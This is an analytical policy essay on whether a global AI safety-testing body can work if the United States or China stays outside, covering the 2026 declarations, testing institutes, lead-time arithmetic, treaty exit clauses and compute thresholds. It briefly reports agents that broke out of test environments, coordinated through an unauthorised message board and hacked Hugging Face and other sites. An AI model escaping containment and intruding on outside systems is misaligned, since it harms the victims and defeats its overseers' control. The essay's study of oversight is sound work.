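# Whether a global AI safety-testing body can work if rival states stay outside it

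## The proposals for a global testing body, and who has not signed them

A global AI safety-testing body would be an international institution that evaluates the most capable AI models, or that checks and recognises evaluations by others. None exists yet. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, the leaders of some twenty countries and about 400 researchers called for such an institution, or for steps towards one. Neither the United States nor China signed the two texts that governments put forward, and these two countries have most of the relevant hardware. The United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

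### Models, tests and verification

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Developers train such a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, step by step until the output improves. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it, or remove the refusals its developer built in. Some companies publish their weights, but others guard them closely, so an outside tester's request for full access is a sensitive one.

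Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Frontier training needs so much compute that it requires many specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity. Outsiders are more likely to be able to see compute than anything else that goes into a model.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The research group METR, for example, gives models software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long it takes skilled people. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model of March 2024 could complete tasks of about four minutes, and a model from two years later could complete tasks of twelve hours. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least" 16 hours, because the model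 was near the top of what its existing tasks could measure. Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests, and a score is often only a lower bound on ability. Scores also depend on elicitation, the tester's work to bring out a model's abilities, because the same model does better with good tools, careful prompting and more computing time.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state or company keeps to agreed rules. An evaluator studies the one model it is given, usually with the developer's help, but a verifier has to consider what it has not been shown. That could be a second model, a training run in a data centre missing from the official list, or a version that the developer swapped in after the test. The verifier also has to allow for the possibility that a developer or government may have good reason to hide something.

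### What the companies asked for

The June proposals came from companies that build frontier models and were mainly about verification. In the Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that AI was doing a growing share of the company's development work. As of May, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. They argued that a system able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are prepared for it. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and wrote that Anthropic would expect to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

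They attached demanding conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check on the others. Anthropic conceded that even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder here than in other kinds of arms control. A training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, its inputs have ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continues while the rest pause could take the lead. The essay cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that verification of complex technology can work, but added that such regimes took decades to build. Anthropic did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

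Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* called the company "short on specifics" and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that it was really calling for a slowdown. The suspicion has some basis, because a promise to pause once verification exists requires nothing of the company until someone builds the verification, but that is not a reason to avoid building it.

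OpenAI followed on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

Its membership was less settled. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of a mechanism that countries around the world, including China, might join. The comparison then was with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that in June,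 after AI executives had lunch with heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries". In July, Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). These are three different institutions, and they would have different outside states, meaning states that can develop or host frontier models but have not joined.

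Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July, started from a national body and hoped for an international one later. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. The AI version would work like this:

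- The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates it regularly. Any model that scores above the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", and smaller or weaker models are exempt.
- Developers at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails.
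- In time the body writes its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.
- Once the procedure has proved itself, a pass becomes a condition for deployment in the United States.

The last step could affect companies outside the United States, because Hassabis would apply the rules to frontier models from any country, whether or not their weights are public. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then have to submit to the test even if China itself had not joined, but a developer that sold only in its home market could ignore it.

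Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented these ideas together and added the domestic plan of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day. The proposals all call for testing, but the three bodies they invoke (an aviation regulator, FINRA and the IAEA) get their authority in different ways. An aviation regulator has legal force over the companies in its own territory. FINRA works because firms need its approval to do business. The IAEA can inspect only where states have accepted inspection, and it is the only one of the three designed to take rival governments into account.

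### From the September Call to the Paris declaration

By September, after a string of incidents, the demand had reached heads of government. In one of them, in July, a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September the office of the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signers headed by the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Stubb.

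The signers made three demands. The first was that companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. The second was that governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The third, cautiously worded, was that members of the United Nations should build on their existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Somewhat surprisingly, the institution would not run tests itself, a task the signers gave to companies and independent evaluators.

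None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on the list. Two days later the Council, chaired by France, held what the Center on International Cooperation calls its first meeting devoted specifically to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei told the Council that an international system might include narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A 1972 convention already bans the weapons themselves, but it has no inspectors. Amodei said the system might also include ways for states to evaluate frontier capabilities and verify commitments, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a duty to notify others of serious incidents. Altman asked for common ways to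 measure capabilities and risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents like the attack on his company.

The governments disagreed more than the guests did. Shang and Tan (2026) summarise their statements in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report on the same meeting. France's foreign minister wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. Russia's delegate held that each state should decide on controls for itself. China's ambassador made a general appeal for cooperation, while the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that fast progress was no reason to pause. The day before, President Trump had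 told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The researchers' open letter of 13 October had a narrower aim. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), its roughly 400 signers, from 34 countries and including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were concerned with models capable of cyberattacks. They wanted developers to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also wanted an international body to set the containment standards and keep a registry of significant incidents, which would eventually be open to the public. They argued that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. Reuters also reported that Yann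 LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents are mostly engineering failures, and that Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thought the bloc's existing AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. LeCun's view is a limited objection to the letter, because containment standards are meant to deal with engineering failures, and a registry of them would be useful whatever one thinks about existential risk.

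The second governmental text came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and also published the list of signatories.

| | Governments |
|---|---|
| Signed both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
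| Signed only the September Call (names as of 21 September) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission |
| Signed only the Paris declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Signed neither | United States, China, Russia, India, South Korea and all others |

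Nine companies also signed in Paris: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. These figures follow the Dutch government's list; Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, so two of the most important American developers have accepted commitments that their government has not. Google and Meta did not sign either, and no Chinese company is on the list.

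Those commitments are broad and rather soft. The signatories will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and build a public repository of testing tools and results. Developers will disclose capabilities and known risks, and will set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text goes no further towards a new international arrangement than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", in connection with incident reports.

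CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks force. As Stanciuc points out, the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits. This is the most serious gap, because an evaluator can report that a model gives real help to a bomb-maker when nobody has agreed that this result should stop its release. Macron, announcing the text on the day of the meeting, had defended it by writing that the participants shared a diagnosis and had all made commitments on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for those who develop the models. Supporters can also point to a clause that commits signatories to strict compliance with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which would make any enforcement national. That is a reasonable reply for France or Japan, but it does little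 about a model built in a country whose government has not signed.

Incident reporting comes up in the September Call, in the researchers' letter, in Paris, and in what all four invited speakers told the Security Council. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal on it between the United States and China. Verification of limits on development has far less support. The companies raised it in June and the September Call uses the word, but no government has yet said how it would be done.

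### What exists already

Several governments run institutes that test frontier models, among them Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. These institutes depend on agreement with the developers. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI made arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An American executive order of June 2026 created a separate, voluntary framework under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

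A foreign institute needs consent from the developer's home government as well as from the developer. According to Reuters, the Trump administration had for a time blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. The administration could cut off this access even though Britain is a close American ally and AISI is one of the best-known testing institutes in the world.

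The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of these institutes. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement", which fairly describes the work, as members compare methods, hold workshops and agree on good practice.

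The Network is still active. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance covers benchmark choice, the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, elicitation, and log-keeping. The members plan to work on AI agents next. The Paris signatories named the Network as a body that could help make results comparable between countries. This work is necessary because two institutes cannot settle a dispute about a model if they score it differently. But the Network has announced no power to demand a model, enter a data centre or rule on whether anyone has broken a promise.

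The United States is a founding member of the technical network but stays away from the political texts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, states that CAISI's participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is not a member, and it is hard to imagine it applying to join on that basis. Chinese institutions have been building alternatives. In July 2026 a Chinese research academy launched an international initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will be based in Shanghai. Both appear in the survey by Tanner and colleagues. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the only forum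 that includes every government, but it is limited to discussion. It first met in July and has a mandate for only one more session. The scientific panel that informs it declined to make policy recommendations.

The proposals give a global testing body such different jobs that the question must be for which tasks, and under which conditions, it can work without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, or without one of them. Writing a common test, examining a model that its developer hands over, keeping a registry of incidents, and proving that a rival has stopped training differ in difficulty and in whose participation they require. It also matters which country is absent. A body with the United States but not China would have most of the world's AI computing power within its membership, while one with China but not the United States would have perhaps a sixth. A body with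 neither would depend on companies choosing to submit their models and on their governments allowing it.

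## What the body can do with members only

If a leading AI power stays out of a testing body, the body can still do some jobs almost as well, but delaying or capping development may become pointless.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | What an absent AI power takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Experts, test tasks, strong models to try them on | Common settings and scoring rules | Its best models as test material, and its acceptance of the scores |
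| Published results | Access to a model by download, purchase or consent | Comparable findings on named models | Findings on models its developers have not released |
| Incident warnings | Reports from developers and victims | Alerts and a registry | Reports of near misses inside its laboratories |
| Certification | A test, a pass mark, a regulator able to refuse sale | Permission to sell in members' markets | Control over models it uses at home |
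| Convening | A threshold, and notice that a model has crossed it | A meeting, perhaps a joint response | Early notice, and a government whose decision matters |
| Delay or cap | Promises from all developers near the frontier, and checks on them | Time | Possibly all the time gained |

### Tests, results and warnings

Work on test methods suffers least from the absence of rival states. The existing network of institutes finished its guidance for evaluators without China, and anyone can use a published method. But a rival that had no part in writing the tests has little reason to accept the scores, and the two sides already publish very different figures for the gap between them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the American testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. China Daily's *China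 narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Both figures could be correct, because one measures time and the other performance, but without a common method each government can quote the one it prefers.

The CAISI test also shows that publishing results works across borders. DeepSeek had released the model's weights, so the American testers needed no consent from the company or from Beijing, and they reportedly found the model weaker than its developer's technical report suggests. Members could do the same with anything an outside developer releases or sells, but their tests would often come late. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A body that could examine only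 published weights would therefore be studying abilities that closed models had reached months earlier, and it could not examine unreleased models at all.

Warnings about incidents can come from victims as well as from the developer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists places besides Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents got into during the summer, including a German software wiki that they used as a message board, a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations. The United States did not sign the September Call, but Germany and Australia did, and victims there can report to a registry without US permission. Victims cannot report an escape that a laboratory contained before it reached anyone, and those cases may be the most useful to other developers. The largest powers may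 also prefer their own channel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would warn those two governments but not necessarily anyone else.

### Certificates and meetings

Certification depends on the members' own regulators to enforce it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate", where a regulator uses independent evaluations to decide whether a developer may deploy a model. If the results are not good enough, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. As in Hassabis's plan, developers from non-member states must also meet these requirements if they want customers in member states. Access to large markets may give those developers' governments a reason to join.

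Requiring a certificate before a model can be sold still leaves gaps. People can download open weights without buying anything, and a developer can use a model in its own laboratory without applying for a certificate. The requirement can also put members' own businesses at a disadvantage, because they may have to wait for a model that competitors elsewhere are already using.

The body can convene governments only if someone notices that a model has crossed the threshold. Governments have often set thresholds in compute, commonly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, instead of in abilities because, as Belfield explains, people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after deployment. Members can order their own developers to announce training runs above the threshold in advance, but they cannot order developers in outside states to do so. This matters less if the leading developers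 are in member states. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A body that included the United States could therefore expect to meet some months before a Chinese model reached the same level, while a body without it might first hear of a frontier model at its release. Outside states can still attend the meeting, as the United States and China both did at the Security Council in September.

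These functions still work when rival states stay outside, because their value to members depends little on what outsiders do. A finding about one model stays true even if nobody has tested another, and a regulator can refuse a licence in its own territory whatever happens abroad. A delay depends more on outsiders. It protects against accidents in members' own laboratories, which has some value after the past summer, but its larger purpose is to give everyone time to prepare for a dangerous ability. That time ends when the first developer outside the agreement reaches the ability.

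### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that the members include the United States but not China, and that the members are seven months ahead of it. That figure is Epoch AI's average. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also uses it, but in that paper's scenario China has signed and the gap is between two members.

Let each generation of models take *T* months to build, and let members hold each finished generation back for *d* months of testing before they go on to the next. Members then complete generation *n* after *n*(*T* + *d*) months. Outsiders, who hold nothing back, reach the same level after *nT* + 7 months. Subtracting the first from the second gives

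lead after *n* generations = 7 − *n* × *d*

The building time cancels out, so how much of their lead the members lose depends only on the number of generations and the length of the hold. A two-month hold cuts the seven-month lead to five months, then three, then one, and the fourth generation puts the members a month behind. A three-month hold cuts it to four months, then one, and the third generation puts them two months behind. The lead is therefore gone after roughly three generations.

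Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. Outsiders may depend on the leaders' models, so a delay for the leaders would delay them too. Testing may also run while development continues. If a share *c* of each delay passes on to outsiders, and a share *a* of the testing adds no development time, the members lose *d* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) months of their lead per generation. The next table shows how many generations it takes for the lead to disappear.

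| Assumptions | Two-month hold | Three-month hold |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month lead, outsiders do not slow | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Four-month lead (the smallest gap since 2023) | 2 | 1.3 |
| Fourteen-month lead (the largest) | 7 | 4.7 |
| Seven-month lead, half of each delay passes on to outsiders | 7 | 4.7 |
| Seven-month lead, half of the testing runs alongside development | 7 | 4.7 |
| Seven-month lead, both of these | 14 | 9.3 |

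If outsiders only copied, *c* would be 1 and the members could wait indefinitely without losing their lead. But it is risky for members to rely on this. Parrack warns that a rival could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, or by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). An outsider that is good at copying slows down when the leaders do, but it may need only one successful theft to catch up.

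Members have more control over testing that runs alongside development. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor. For a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing but could keep training the next one. annawang argues that a ban on training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions and would let untried improvements pile up. Short tests may miss faults that take longer to find, such as some that appear when many agents work together or over long tasks.

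Parrack objects to measuring the American advantage in months. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, and Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one does research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A generation that took the American laboratory four months would then take the Chinese one more than seven, and the gain would more than make up for a three-month hold. Careful work might also save time, since failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument is serious, but the lead has not grown in that way so far. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a gap of up to nine months as possible in November. Both that figure and CAISI's eight months are close to the average since 2023. Parrack expects compute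 to count for more as AI does more of the research, so the past may be a poor guide.

### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November essay proposes a rule of about this size, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. The key passage, quoted in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), recommends an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, the developer may not use the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". The rule would not in itself stop the developer from selling the model or continuing research with older ones.

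Because research continues during the wait, the delay is shorter than the simple formula suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In their simulation, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days in total, however many generations came before it, because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, but he calls these figures highly uncertain. The two estimates come from closely related forecasting models, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

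If outsiders did not slow at all, a 126-day delay would leave the members almost three months of a seven-month lead but would erase a four-month one. So the United States looks able to accept a domestic wait of this length with China outside, but not by a wide margin.

A seven-month lead also gives members much less time than Amodei wanted. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Members who slowed by one year would end up five months behind an outsider that had not slowed, and those who slowed by two years would end up seventeen months behind. Amodei's plan puts coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, and he rejects a full pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026),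 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that there are other ways to restrain it and that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. A seven-month lead does leave room for precautions that take a few months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires international coordination because the American lead is much shorter than that.

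Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between this and Amodei's longer recommendation to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors. This is the same problem on a smaller scale, as a company acting alone restrains itself less than it asks all companies to do together. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the offer as hopelessly inadequate, assuming that six more generations might remain before the critical point. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's model gives a delay of only 37 days. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research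 continues.

Members might do better to regulate how developers use their compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory takes extra safety compute from the customers' share, it develops new capabilities on the same schedule and loses none of its lead. In the baseline case, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point, even under the best such rule Gan tested. These percentages depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works, and customers who get worse service may turn to an untested foreign AI model. Still, such a rule depends much less on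 the cooperation of absent states than a delay does.

### When the leader is outside

If the United States stayed out and China joined, members would begin seven months behind. By the same formula, a hold of two to three months per generation would put them 13 to 16 months behind after three generations. The frontier would move as fast as before, so the world would gain no extra time before dangerous abilities first appear. Restraint by the second-placed country could still delay the spread of those abilities, particularly if its developers publish their weights. China would also have little reason to accept. Salib (2026) and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and this arrangement would push it further back.

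The information and market functions would work better, because American companies sell abroad. Members could test the models sold in their countries and refuse to certify those that failed. Testing before release would depend on the American government, which blocked Britain's institute from getting early access to American models for part of this year.

If both powers stayed outside, as they have with the Paris declaration, possible members could reach roughly a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They would have no lead to give up, and a cap set at today's frontier would not restrict any of their own developers. The body could still write tests, examine released models, collect reports from victims and control sales. Frontier development would be delayed only if companies such as Anthropic chose to delay their own work.

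### The right to leave

States that agree to restraint will want a way out in case an outsider catches up. Finke examines this for a treaty that limits training compute. A *relaxation condition* is an event that raises the limit, while a *termination condition* is one that ends the treaty. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed, but some weaker states have not. No signatory can switch off another's data centres, so states comply mainly out of fear for their reputations.

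Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The conditions are harder to choose when some states stay outside the treaty. One possible condition is a period without serious AI incidents, but Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A state catching up from outside the treaty would have that motive.

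A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke derives the four months from construction times. An outside state that had been far behind might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound by the limit when the outsider's centre opened. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements compared in an earlier study.

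The figure depends on three assumptions: that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up, that the limit corresponds to roughly one large American data centre's share of a frontier run, and that construction does not get faster. It also works best if members notice the building site early. If they noticed two months late, the centre could open two months before members were free, although the outsider would still have to train its model. An outsider that stole a model's weights would not need to build anything on this scale first.

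A notice period gives members a reason to leave early when their lead is shrinking. In the example with a three-month hold, the members' lead is down to four months after one generation. A member that waited any longer to give notice could lose the rest of its lead before it was free to act, so a cautious government would announce its departure almost as soon as the restraint began to put it at a disadvantage. Shorter notice would ease that fear, but members could then rely less on each other's promises.

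Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Even without the clause, the general law of treaties lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members would probably qualify. That seems doubtful if the treaty's drafters had argued about outsiders from the start, because they could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen this.

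## Which models and activities would be tested

States have to agree on which models a testing body covers before they can join or leave it. Governments tend to favour criteria that exclude their own developers. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for the European Union's strictest AI rules, to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). James Lewis, writing for the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, recalls that in talks on conventional arms China was careful to suggest limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

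The criterion for choosing which models to test also affects what anyone can check. Outsiders can partly observe training compute, but testers need access to a model to measure its abilities, and they need to know what its customers do with it to enforce a rule about use. Company accounts show revenue, though a state laboratory may have none to report.

### The thresholds now in force

The EU's AI Act and the laws of three American states all start from training compute.

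| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and able to produce language, or images or video from text | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, model with "systemic risk" | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
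| New York | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and outside audits from 1 January 2028 |

The EU's compute thresholds are not strict cutoffs. The lower one is only indicative, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a model above the higher one matches the most advanced models, but its provider can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market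 access* (Stan, 2026).

The three state laws follow a common template, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares in detail. Their compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train is subject to the EU's strictest duties but not to the states' duties. Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. Senate negotiators have a draft that would override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

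A threshold near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP may outlast the laws that use it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds reference points near that number in South Korea's AI law and in a Chinese standards framework, and reports that the House draft aims at a comparable threshold.

### Four ways to draw the line

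| Line | Example of a rule | A case it catches | A case it misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A very large new model that nobody has tested yet | A small model trained on a larger one's outputs | Badly: the same ability takes less compute each year, while more ordinary models pass the line |
| Measured capability | A score above a set mark | A small model that is unusually good at finding software flaws | An ability that testers failed to bring out | Tests become too easy and need replacing |
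| Type of use | The EU's list of high-risk areas | A modest program that ranks job applicants | A powerful general model before anyone has misused it | Fairly well, though new uses keep appearing |
| Developer size | Annual revenue above $500 million | A small laboratory owned by a large group | A new laboratory living on investors' money | Growth and inflation bring in more firms, while dangerous abilities become cheaper to build |

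A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and in the EU it must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. But a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would miss models as able as those that took nearly 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when legislators chose the number.

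As developers use more compute, models that are no longer remarkable cross the compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models could pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can change the threshold on its own authority. An international body whose members all had to agree would probably be slower.

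Regulators also have to decide how to count compute when one company further trains another's model. Suppose a company takes a model that needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of its own training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds later training to the original run, so on a plain reading the total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> makes the result a frontier model. In the EU, the Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if it adds more than one third of the original compute. This company has added 22 percent, so it would have none of a provider's duties.

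A threshold based on measured capability comes closer to the danger. Lewis points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which governments restrict missile exports by payload and range, but doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set limits that would last. His doubt is reasonable for fixed scores, given how soon METR's tasks became too easy. The body could revise its tests every year, but each revision would also change whose models it covered, so members would argue over it. Comparing each model with the current best avoids fixed scores, but a model then drops out of scope once others overtake it, even though it remains just as useful to a bomb-maker. According to the findings of a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, not the one that became law, models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

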